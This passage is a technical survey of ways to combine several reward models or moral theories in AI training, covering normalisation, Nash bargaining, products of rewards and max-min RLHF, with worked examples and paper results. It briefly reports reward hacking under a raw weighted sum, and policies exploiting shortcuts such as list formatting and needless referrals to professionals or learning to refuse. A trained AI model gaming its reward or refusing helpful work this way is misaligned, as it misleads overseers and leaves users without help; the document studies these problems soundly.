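A commenter on his post objected that equal range makes behaviour depend on very remote possibilities, and suggested scaling each theory so that one extra dollar has the same value on all of them. This ties the scale to choices people really face. But the commenter then noticed that when a theory has diminishing returns, spending less on it raises the value of the next dollar. Normalising therefore lowers the theory's weight, which leads to further cuts, until the theory receives nothing.

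### Theories that differ in strength

Abdullah's two versions of utilitarianism seem to share a unit already, since they agree about humans and differ only over whether animals also count. Normalising both to equal variance removes this agreement. Suppose that, across all options, the effects on animals are independent of the effects on humans and have three times the variance. The theory that counts animals then has twice the standard deviation of the other, so after normalisation a benefit to a human counts half as much on that theory as on the other.

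A natural remedy is to first combine theories that share a unit, weighting them by credence, and then normalise only between the resulting groups. This requires judging which theories share a unit, which is much easier for two kinds of utilitarianism than for utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

A harder case is a theory on which everything matters ten times as much as it does on ordinary utilitarianism. The two theories would rank every option and every gamble identically. If choice-worthiness only represents these rankings, they are the same theory, and normalisation should treat them alike. If reasons can be stronger without changing any ranking, normalisation erases a real difference. That difference would affect decisions once the person also had some credence in a third theory that disagreed with both.

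Someone who believes that the stakes can really be higher on one theory than on another can also reject the principle of equal say. They can argue that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that a theory with higher stakes should perhaps prevail more often. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. They think it clearly matters if no true exchange rate exists and we need a substitute, and that it also matters if one exists but following it would give some theories too much influence.

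Their example of too much influence is a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose someone thinks this theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and otherwise accepts utilitarianism. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, that person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. This seems a good reason to limit a theory's influence whatever the true exchange rate, but the limit doesn't have to give every theory exactly equal influence.

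If a theory sets no upper or lower bound on value, its range can be infinite, and normalising to equal range would then give it no influence. Its variance can still be finite if extreme options are rare enough. Suppose the chance that an option affects more than N lives is proportional to 1/Nᵃ for large N. The variance is then finite only if a is greater than 2, while the average gap between two options is finite if a is greater than 1. With a = 1.5, normalising to equal variance would give the theory no influence, however confident we were that it was true.

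### Trolley problems in a grid world

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests variance voting on artificial agents in versions of the trolley problem set on a small grid. In the simplest version, the agent can let a runaway trolley hit X people or reach a switch that diverts the trolley onto one bystander. The agent's two moral theories are utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and a form of deontology (ethics based on rules) that counts only harm the agent causes.

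An agent takes many steps, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to decide which variance to equalise. For each theory, they estimate the total future choice-worthiness of every action, given how the agent will actually behave afterwards. They then calculate the variance of these estimates across the actions available in each state, and average it over the states the agent encounters. This resembles the broad version but covers only one small world.

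Ecoffet and Lehman compare variance voting with Nash voting, which is named after Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to Nash bargaining. In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and uses a limited budget to vote for or against actions. Each agent's votes are weighted by the credence in its theory, and the action with the highest total wins. The agents can vote tactically, whereas variance voting makes the votes reflect each theory's real preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that Nash voting becomes variance voting if the agents must keep their votes proportional to the real gaps in value between actions, each vote uses up budget equal to its square, and the agents use their whole budget. The proof assumes that the votes don't affect which states are visited.

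| Situation | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley onto one person, or do nothing | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | A larger X favours diverting |
| Push one man in front of the trolley, divert it onto two people, or do nothing | Pushes or does nothing | Diverts when the credences are close |
| Divert it onto one person, do nothing, or cause a "doomsday" | Doomsday makes no difference | Doomsday makes the agent divert less often |

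Nash voting ignores the stakes in the first situation because each voter can influence only one decision and spends its whole budget on it, however slight its preference. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode and hid the size of the second, voters saved some of their budget if the first was minor. In the second situation, diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise but neither theory's first choice. Nash voting began to choose it occasionally after voters were trained without knowing which theory they were competing against.

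The doomsday option scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so an agent following either theory would never choose it. To estimate its effect, we can treat the problem as a single choice, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10 as in training. Without doomsday, the standard deviations are 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With ten people on the track, the agent then diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviations to about 140 and 4.5, and the required credence to 78%. This is the same as Abdullah's problem. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that removing inferior options would solve it in more complicated cases.

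Variance voting corrected for differences in units. When Ecoffet and Lehman raised deontology's penalty for diverting the trolley from 1 to 10, variance voting gave the same decisions, while the plain credence-weighted sum gave very different ones. The experiments illustrate the methods more than they measure their performance, since each used one training run in a tiny world, and training with Nash voting was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either voting method for every purpose.

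### Avoiding the comparison

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that people should divide their credence between narrower moral hypotheses instead of whole theories, and maximise expected value over those, which leaves no theories to compare. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that value comparisons still need to be justified, because the problem isn't specific to theories. Someone unsure whether it is wrong to eat fish still has to judge how bad eating it would be if it is wrong, compared with how much they would lose by giving it up if it isn't. The reply also gives a way to apply Carr's method.

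Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply Nash bargaining. This method multiplies the theories' gains over a disagreement point, so it needs no common unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choice-worthiness.

The result of Nash bargaining depends on how we divide up decisions. Suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and in commonsense morality, on which the choice about killing does. If she takes the choices separately, Nash bargaining has her toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, it tends to favour donating to prevent extinction and not killing anyone, which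 is nearly the best outcome on both theories. Equal variance applied to each choice separately would also give two ties. The broad version of equal variance gives the better combination whether she takes the choices separately or together, because it uses the same scale for both.

Their other reason concerns compromise. James wants to divide a sum of money between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare because he is unsure how much animals matter. If value is proportional to spending under both theories, maximising expected choice-worthiness means giving everything to one cause, except in a tie. Nash bargaining can recommend splitting the money, but a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores just as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss.

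Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, take the wish to split resources more seriously. They point out that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credence in the theories that favour each cause, and develop a different bargaining method that supports this practice.

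## Multiplying rewards and Nash bargaining

Nash bargaining multiplies gains instead of adding them, and a product does not depend on units. If someone multiplies every helpfulness score by a positive number c, each answer's product becomes

(c·r₁)·r₂ = c·(r₁·r₂).

Multiplying one reward model's scores by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the answers stay in the same order. In the car example, helpfulness times harmlessness is 0 for A, 6 for B, 3.8 for C and 0 for D. B, the general method, wins, and would still win if we tripled the harmlessness scores.

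With a KL penalty, a team should use the logarithm of the product as the reward. A change of unit then only adds log c to every answer's reward, and a constant like this cancels. The optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·(r₁(y)·r₂(y))^(1/β).

If β is 1 and the reference policy gives the four answers equally often, the policy gives B 61% of the time and C 39%, whatever units the rewards are in. It never gives A or D, because each scores 0 on one reward.

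A team can make one reward more important by raising it to a higher power. With r₁·r₂², a 1% rise in harmlessness makes up for a fall of about 2% in helpfulness, and C beats B by 7.22 to 7.2. Using equal powers means valuing equal percentage changes equally, which is still a judgement about importance, although it involves no units.

### Nash's four conditions

In 1950 John Nash studied two people who can both gain from an agreement. If they fail to agree, they get the disagreement point, which is worth d₁ to one and d₂ to the other. They can agree on lotteries, and at least one possible agreement is better than d for both. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, list the four conditions that Nash placed on a solution:

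- **Pareto optimality.** No other outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry.** Swapping the two people makes no difference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing outcomes that the rule did not choose leaves its choice the same. (Arrow's condition of the same name is about ranking pairs of options.)
- **Invariance to affine transformations.** Changing either person's zero or unit does not change the chosen outcome.

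Only one rule meets all four. It chooses the outcome with the highest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁)·(u₂ − d₂),

among those where both gains are positive.

To see why, we use the fourth condition to move the disagreement point to zero and rescale the rewards so that the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). No available outcome can now have a sum above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. If we add every outcome with non-negative rewards and a sum of at most 2, the enlarged set is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Removing the added outcomes doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

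In the car example, with the zero at (0, 0), we divide helpfulness by 5 and harmlessness by 1.2 to put B at (1, 1). The sums for A, C and D are then 1.6, 1.98 and 1.67, all below B's sum of 2.

The product therefore also has an exchange rate, which depends on the winner's gains. At B, one point of harmlessness counts as much as 5/1.2 ≈ 4.17 points of helpfulness. This rate lies between 2.5 and 4.29, the range in which a weighted sum picks B.

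### A family that runs from the average to the minimum

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, combine the rewards of M groups of people with the isoelastic family of welfare functions,

W = ((r₁^α + … + r_M^α) / M)^(1/α), with α ≤ 1.

The formula is undefined at α = 0, so the family uses its limit there, the geometric mean, which ranks options exactly as the product does. As α falls, the lowest reward matters more. On the car scores, three members of the family each rank a different answer highest.

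| α | Meaning | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | **4** | 3.1 | 1.95 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0 | **2.45** | 1.95 | 0 |
| −∞ | Lowest reward | 0 | 1.2 | **1.9** | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues identify α = 0 as the only member of the family whose choice stays the same when the unit of each reward is changed separately. Only α = 1 gives the same choice when the zero of each reward is changed separately. Bradley–Terry rewards need a choice that neither change affects, and no member of the family provides one unless something else sets the zero.

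### The arbitrariness moves to the zero

Adding 4 to every helpfulness score, or 10 to every score on both rewards, doesn't change how well the rewards fit the comparisons, but it does change the products.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | **6** | 3.8 | 0 |
| 4 added to helpfulness | 0 | 10.8 | **11.4** | 8 |
| 10 added to both rewards | **180** | 168 | 142.8 | 120 |

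If we allow lotteries and multiply expected rewards, a mixture does better than C in the second row. Giving B with probability p and C otherwise has a product of

(6 + 3p)·(1.9 − 0.7p) = 11.4 + 1.5p − 2.1p²,

which peaks at p = 0.36. The best policy gives B about 36% of the time and C 64%.

The third row shows what happens when a team adds a large constant to keep all the scores positive. Since

(c + r₁)·(c + r₂) = c² + c·(r₁ + r₂) + r₁·r₂,

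a large c makes the middle term dominate, and the product ranks answers much as the raw sum does. The units then matter again. If we triple the harmlessness scores before adding 10, B wins with 204. Zhong and colleagues add a constant of this kind, large enough to make every reward positive. They note that it cancels from the comparisons but that different constants can lead to different best policies.

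Raw Bradley–Terry scores are often negative, and two negative numbers have a positive product. Without such a constant, an answer that scored −3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness would tie with B.

### Choosing a disagreement point

A team can set each reward's zero at the score of a chosen outcome rather than at an arbitrary number. Subtracting that score removes any constant added to the reward, and multiplying the rewards then keeps their units from affecting how outcomes are ranked. The team still has to decide which outcome to use.

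In some negotiations, the disagreement point (the outcome if talks fail) is obvious. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sale, where the seller keeps the goods and the buyer keeps the money. The paper studies how to assign houses to people, where leaving someone without a house is not an option. It uses a random assignment as the disagreement point because everyone starts with an equal claim. A pair of reward models has no obvious disagreement point, and several candidates seem reasonable. For each candidate, the table gives the policy with the highest product of expected gains.

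| Disagreement point | Helpfulness and harmlessness there | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0 | 0 and 0 | B |
| One of the four answers at random | 3.75 and 1.275 | 74% B, 26% C |
| B, C or D at random | 2.33 and 1.70 | 20% B, 80% C |
| A reference policy that refuses 70% of the time and gives A, B and C 10% each | 1.5 and 1.71 | 5% B, 95% C |
| Refusal (D) | 0 and 2 | None improves on both |

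The reference policy is perhaps the most natural choice of disagreement point, since training starts there and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards it. But the compromise then depends on how the starting model behaves. Starting from a model that often refuses leads to a more cautious policy than starting from one that answers freely.

Using a random answer as the disagreement point brings back the problem that normalisation had. The best policy never gives A, yet removing A from the list shifts most of the probability from B to C. Nash's third condition assumes that the disagreement point stays fixed when options are removed, but an average over the available answers changes.

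If refusal (D) is the default, every other answer to the car question is more helpful than the default but less harmless, so the product of its two gains is negative. If a team used these products as rewards anyway, D would have the highest reward, zero, and the policy would learn to refuse.

Nash's rule excludes outcomes below the disagreement point, but a training algorithm needs a reward for every answer the policy samples. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) adds a small constant before taking logarithms, which handles zeros, and considers only policies with no negative totals. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Nash bargaining to divide one reward model's score among an answer's sentences, and raises non-positive values to a small positive floor.

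A floor can give bad results if many answers fall below the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is a random answer and the four car answers are scored one at a time, none of them gains on both rewards, so the floor replaces one gain in each product. The products are then 4.25 times the floor for A, 1.25 times for B, 0.63 times for C and 0.73 times for D. A scores highest because its product no longer depends on how far its harmlessness falls below the disagreement point.

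The product is also very sensitive to errors when a gain is just above the zero. If B's harmlessness gain is 0.05, an error of 0.05 in its score either doubles B's product or reduces it to zero. A gap of 0.05 means that annotators prefer one answer 51.2% of the time, which a reward model can hardly detect. Zhong and colleagues guard against such errors by judging each policy on the least favourable rewards plausible given the comparisons. This makes the policy more cautious where data are scarce, but it doesn't help decide where to set the zero.

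Abebe and colleagues point out that ignoring both the zero point and the unit of each person's scale has counterintuitive effects. Suppose everyone prefers the same house and considers the others equally good. One person would gain 1,000 units from getting the better house, and everyone else would gain one unit. After subtracting the value of a random house and rescaling, their preferences are identical, so everyone gets the same chance of the better house.

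The pancake recipes from the section on normalisation are a similar case. The two rewards rank them in opposite orders with evenly spaced scores, so if the disagreement point is a recipe chosen at random, no mixture of recipes improves on it under both rewards.

Adding or removing a reward can also change the gains on the others in surprising ways. Abebe and colleagues study cases where removing some people leaves one of those who remain worse off. The same can happen with rewards. Suppose one answer gains 2, 2 and 1 on three rewards and another gains 1, 5 and 0.5. The first answer has the higher product, 4 to 2.5. If a team drops the third reward, the second answer has the higher product, 5 to 4, and the gain on the first reward falls from 2 to 1.

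### Multiplying averages or averaging products

A team can multiply the rewards of each answer and average the products, or average each reward first and multiply the averages. The two methods can favour different policies. Fan and colleagues give the example of a policy that earns (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Its average rewards are 0.5 and 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25, but the product is zero on every run, so the average product is also zero. Another policy always earns slightly less than 0.5 on both rewards. Its product of averages is slightly lower than the first policy's, but its average product is much higher.

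In the car example, tossing a coin between complete instructions and a refusal gives average rewards of 4 and 1. Their product is 4, which is higher than C's 3.8, although neither answer has a product above zero. A team that wants each answer to be both helpful and harmless should therefore multiply each answer's rewards before averaging. A mixture can then never have a higher average product than the best single answer, so the split between B and C in the previous examples arises only when we multiply averages.

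Averaging the products is also easier for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, because the team can multiply each answer's scores and train on the result as usual. But this method needs a zero point for each reward on every prompt, which the comparisons don't supply. Multiplying the averages over all prompts needs only one zero point per reward, because the prompts' separate constants average out to a single number. At its optimum, the product of averages behaves like a weighted sum with the same exchange rate between rewards on every prompt, so extra helpfulness on recipes can make up for harm on questions about cars.

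In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) apply a weighted version of the isoelastic family of welfare functions to reward models. They point out that the ordinary approach requires retraining the model whenever the welfare function's parameters change. Their method instead minimises the distance between the expected rewards and a target set of acceptable rewards.

In tasks with many steps, maximizing the average product is the harder problem. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in general. The best action can depend on how much of each reward has already accumulated, so their learning algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total for each reward. It adds the expected future amount to each total and chooses actions to raise the product of these sums.

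They tested the method on a simulated taxi with several routes, each with its own reward for completed trips. It achieved the highest average geometric mean of the methods they tried. The weighted sum did worst, even with the best weights a search found for this measure, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route.

In a second task, agents collected gold, gems and swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword to 50, the agent trained on a weighted sum went from neglecting swords to collecting them and ignoring gems, while the agent trained on the product kept roughly the same mix. Both tasks are good tests of whether a product is unaffected by units. But completed trips and collected gems have an obvious zero, so the results give little guidance on how to set a zero for learned rewards, which have no obvious one.

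### The probability of being good enough

Wang and colleagues use a product of probabilities instead of gains. A probability has a fixed zero, and it can't be negative. They ask for a policy that gives each answer in proportion to how likely the reference policy was to give it and how likely people are to consider it good. With a parameter β to control the strength of training, this is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·P(good | y)^(1/β).

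The optimal policy for a reward u with a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(u(y)/β). The two policies are the same if

u(y) = log P(good | y).

To get this probability from a Bradley–Terry reward, Wang and colleagues define an answer as good if an annotator would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. The probability is then σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score, and the reward for training is

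u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

Any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels in the subtraction. When an answer scores far below the reference, log σ(z) is almost equal to z, so the new reward rises point for point with the old one. When an answer scores far above the reference, the new reward is almost flat. In the opening section's example, where two answers beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the second answer's advantage over the first is now a factor of only 1.01, instead of ten.

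For several rewards, an answer has to be good on all of them. If people's judgements of each property are independent once we fix the prompt and the answer, the probabilities multiply, and the reward is

u(y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ_ref).

The opening section also compared an answer that has a 90% chance of being good on each property with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. Their probabilities of being good on both are 0.81 and 0.45, so training at β = 1 multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8.

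Independence is a strong assumption. An annotator who imagines that the car's owner is asking will probably find complete instructions both more helpful and less harmful than one who imagines a thief. In this example the ranking holds even without independence, because the first answer's probability of being good on both properties must lie between 80% and 90%, and the second's between 44% and 45%. But an answer with a 60% chance on each property could be good on both anywhere from 20% to 60% of the time. Independence puts it at 36%, below the second answer, but the true order could be the reverse, and the separate comparisons contain no information about which order is right.

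#### References and units still matter

The references act as weights. Suppose we set them to the medians of the four car answers, 3.5 for helpfulness and 1.55 for harmlessness. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives A 27% of the time, B 53%, C 17% and D 3%. If we lower the helpfulness reference to 0, nearly every answer is helpful enough, so harmlessness has more influence. C becomes the most likely answer at 37%, and B falls to 29%.

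The annotators' consistency also still affects the policy. If we go back to the medians and more consistent judgements triple all the harmlessness gaps, A falls from 27% to 2% and C rises from 17% to 36%. The effect is strongest for answers far below both references, where the method is nearly the same as adding the raw scores. The probability of beating a reference does seem to be a real quantity that changes with the annotators' consistency, but judgements about a harm can become more predictable without the harm being any greater.

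#### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They first trained on each reward separately. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers to the prompt. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one, whether a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model was used to compare answers.

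The policies trained on transformed rewards also relied less on two shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. In another test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made the results worse, so the zero for each prompt matters in practice as well as in theory.

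For both rewards together, the baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of up to 191 sampled answers. Its lead was largest far from the starting model, where the raw sum suffered from reward hacking. It also led close to the starting model, where there was little hacking, so rewarding balance between the two properties seems to have helped by itself.

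The measure of success counts answers that are good enough on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This favours the method, because the transformed reward is designed to produce such answers. A team willing to accept lower harmlessness for much greater helpfulness might prefer the weighted sum's answers. Wang and colleagues also used the best weights for the raw sum to guide their choice of references, so the method still needed tuning.

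### Bargaining over each training step

Navon and colleagues apply Nash bargaining to the updates made during training instead of the answers. Their method, Nash-MTL, is for models that learn several tasks at once. If the tasks cannot agree on an update, the model stays as it is, so the disagreement point is no change. Let gᵢ be the direction in which task i improves fastest (its gradient). An update Δ improves task i by about gᵢ·Δ. Among updates up to a fixed length, Nash-MTL looks for the one with the highest product of these improvements. The solution has the form

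Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, with gᵢ·Δ = 1/αᵢ,

so a task that the other tasks hinder gets a larger weight.

This gets rid of both the zero and the unit. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gradient, and tripling the reward only makes the gradient three times as long. With two tasks, the solution is to shrink or stretch both gradients to the same length and add them:

Δ ∝ g₁/|g₁| + g₂/|g₂|.

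Nash-MTL is close to normalising the rewards. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each car answer and starts with equal probabilities. The length of each reward's gradient is then proportional to that reward's standard deviation, so the first Nash-MTL step uses the same exchange rate as dividing by standard deviations, 3.8. Like normalising, the method therefore magnifies tiny or noisy differences.

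Navon and colleagues compared Nash-MTL with minimising the sum of the tasks' losses and with minimising their product. They tested the methods on predicting the properties of molecules (QM9) and analysing images of rooms (NYUv2) and streets (Cityscapes). The table gives each method's average drop in performance compared with training a separate model for each task, so a negative number is an improvement.

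| Test | Sum of losses | Product of losses | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 177.6% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| NYUv2 | 5.6% | 4.4% | −4.0% |
| Cityscapes | 22.6% | 14.1% | 6.8% |

The product did better than the sum in all three tests, most clearly on the 11 molecular properties. Navon and colleagues had already normalised those properties to the same variance, but their losses still differed in size because some were easier to learn than others. Nash-MTL did better than both, although weighting tasks by their uncertainty did slightly better than Nash-MTL on Cityscapes, at 5.9%.

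On ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary training of one shared model and 90% for separate models. It took 40.7 seconds per episode instead of 7.3, because it needs a gradient for every task. Recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate to 87%.

### Tests on language models

Nash-MTL has been less reliable on language models. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine established ways of combining rewards, including Nash-MTL and a weighted sum, with a new one. The models were trained to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL and most of the other methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nash-MTL improved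 all three rewards, while the weighted sum still improved two and worsened the third.

In theory, a small enough Nash-MTL step improves every task if the gradients are exact. Reinforcement learning estimates them from a limited number of sampled answers, which may explain why accuracy fell, though Lu and Jiang also find that interference between rewards depends strongly on the model. On the first model, at least, correcting for the size of each gradient was not enough to prevent interference.

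Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on a product more directly in *GTAlign*. They give each answer one score for the user's benefit and one for the model's side of the conversation, and use the geometric mean of the two. They prefer this to a sum because it falls to zero if either score does, and because raising the lower score increases it more.

The zero point is less of a problem here than with Bradley–Terry rewards, because Zhu and colleagues built both scores from defined measures with weights chosen in advance. Answer quality makes up 50% of the user's score and 40% of the model's, and both scores penalise length. The two scores therefore agree much of the time, which makes them easier to combine than helpfulness and harmlessness.

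GTAlign improved the answer quality of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 4.9% over the baselines on four datasets similar to the training data, and by 7.4% on three others. But GTAlign also teaches the model to write out a table of payoffs for itself and the user before it answers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from multiplying the rewards.

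## Maximising the lowest reward

A product favours balanced answers, but a large enough gain on one reward can still make up for a loss on the other. Max-min doesn't allow this. It gives each answer the lower of its two rewards,

m(y) = min(r₁(y), r₂(y)),

and picks the answer with the highest m. While harmlessness is the lower reward, extra helpfulness counts for nothing, and any gain in harmlessness justifies any loss of helpfulness that doesn't make helpfulness the lower one.

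Leximin follows the same rule but breaks ties by the next lowest reward. In the car example, C (the referral to a locksmith) comes first because its lower reward is 1.9, and B (the general method) comes second with 1.2. A (complete instructions) and D (a refusal) tie at 0, and leximin ranks A higher because its other reward is 8 and D's is 2. Learned scores rarely tie exactly, so leximin matters mostly when training cannot raise the lowest reward any further. Max-min then has nothing left to improve, while leximin goes on to raise the next lowest reward.

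Max-min compares the levels of the two rewards, so its result depends on each reward's zero point and unit. The table shows each answer's lower reward under different harmlessness scales.

| Scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.2 | **1.9** | 0 |
| Harmlessness tripled | 0 | **3.6** | 2 | 0 |
| 10 added to harmlessness | **8** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 subtracted from harmlessness | −10 | −8.8 | −8.1 | **−8** |
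| Both rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | **0.6** | 0.25 | 0 |

After we add 10 to the harmlessness reward, helpfulness is the lower reward for every answer, so the rule maximises helpfulness. After we subtract 10 instead, harmlessness is always the lower reward, so the rule maximises harmlessness and picks the refusal.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the rule to groups of people. They were concerned that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons mostly learns what the majority wants. Their objective gives each group u its own reward model and maximises

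min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The method has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups when nobody knows who belongs where:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

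The second stage trains the policy:

1. Calculate each group's average reward for the current policy's answers.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.
4. Repeat.

Sorting the annotators into groups uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the zero of each reward model makes no difference. Finding the group with the lowest average reward depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which the comparisons don't determine. The objective needs only one zero per group, as a product of averages does, because it averages over prompts before taking the minimum.

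Suppose we apply the second stage to the car question, treating helpfulness and harmlessness as two groups. Let β be 1, and let the reference policy give the four answers equally often. Helpfulness then averages 3.75 and harmlessness 1.275, so training raises harmlessness until the policy gives A 5% of the time, B 18%, C 36% and D 40%. At that point harmlessness averages 1.71 and helpfulness 2.06, and raising harmlessness further would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the reward. Harmlessness remains the lower reward throughout, so helpfulness never influences the policy. If we add 10 to the harmlessness scores, training uses only helpfulness instead, and the policy gives A 95% of the time.

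When two average rewards are close, training alternates between raising one and raising the other, which has much the same effect as maximising a weighted sum. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) makes this exact by using a minimax theorem to show that the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted sum of the rewards. The weights in that sum are the ones that minimise the objective's highest achievable value. Max-min therefore still sets an exchange rate between the rewards, but the rate depends on the levels of the scores instead of being chosen by the developers.

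#### The tests of 2024

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of the annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote positive, short ones.

The next experiments used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each of the three tests had two groups with opposing preferences. The sorting stage started with 60 annotators from both groups mixed together and had put everyone in the right group by the fourth round. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The single reward models were trained on data with either equal numbers of annotators from the two groups or ten from the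 first for every one from the second.

| Groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a child / only for a PhD student | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

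The single reward model clearly performed badly for the second group when that group was small. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe equal groups for the max-min models too, so the closest comparison is the middle column, where max-min's advantage is at most 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, one standard error is about 7 points.

They don't report normalising the group rewards before taking the minimum. The good results don't show that the reward levels were comparable, since two reward models trained the same way on similar amounts of data may well have similar average scores by default.

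### When the worst-off group is also small

A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model may be poor, and a rule that tries to protect the group by raising that model's reward may not help much. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found this in *SharedRep-RLHF* when they repeated the film review test. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's results came near the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the annotators.

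One alternative keeps the max-min objective but changes the reward models. All groups share one layer, which learns features from everyone's comparisons, and only a small set of weights on those features is specific to each group. If the majority and the minority both like short reviews, the majority's data help the minority's reward model recognise them.

The film review experiment used GPT-2, with a majority that wanted short text and a minority that gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. The school mathematics experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, and the majority gave the other 80% to brevity while the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation. The table gives the minority's average true score. A max-min policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

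| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing a layer helped most when the minority was small, and on mathematics it did slightly worse once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the pattern.

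Mukherjee and colleagues scaled some ingredients of the true scores, such as length, but they don't report normalising the learned group rewards. The scaling can't carry over to the learned rewards, because they used the true scores only to label the better answer in each pair. Those labels don't set a zero point for the learned rewards. They also don't set a unit, because the simulated annotators never made mistakes, so the size of the learned rewards depends on details such as when training stopped.

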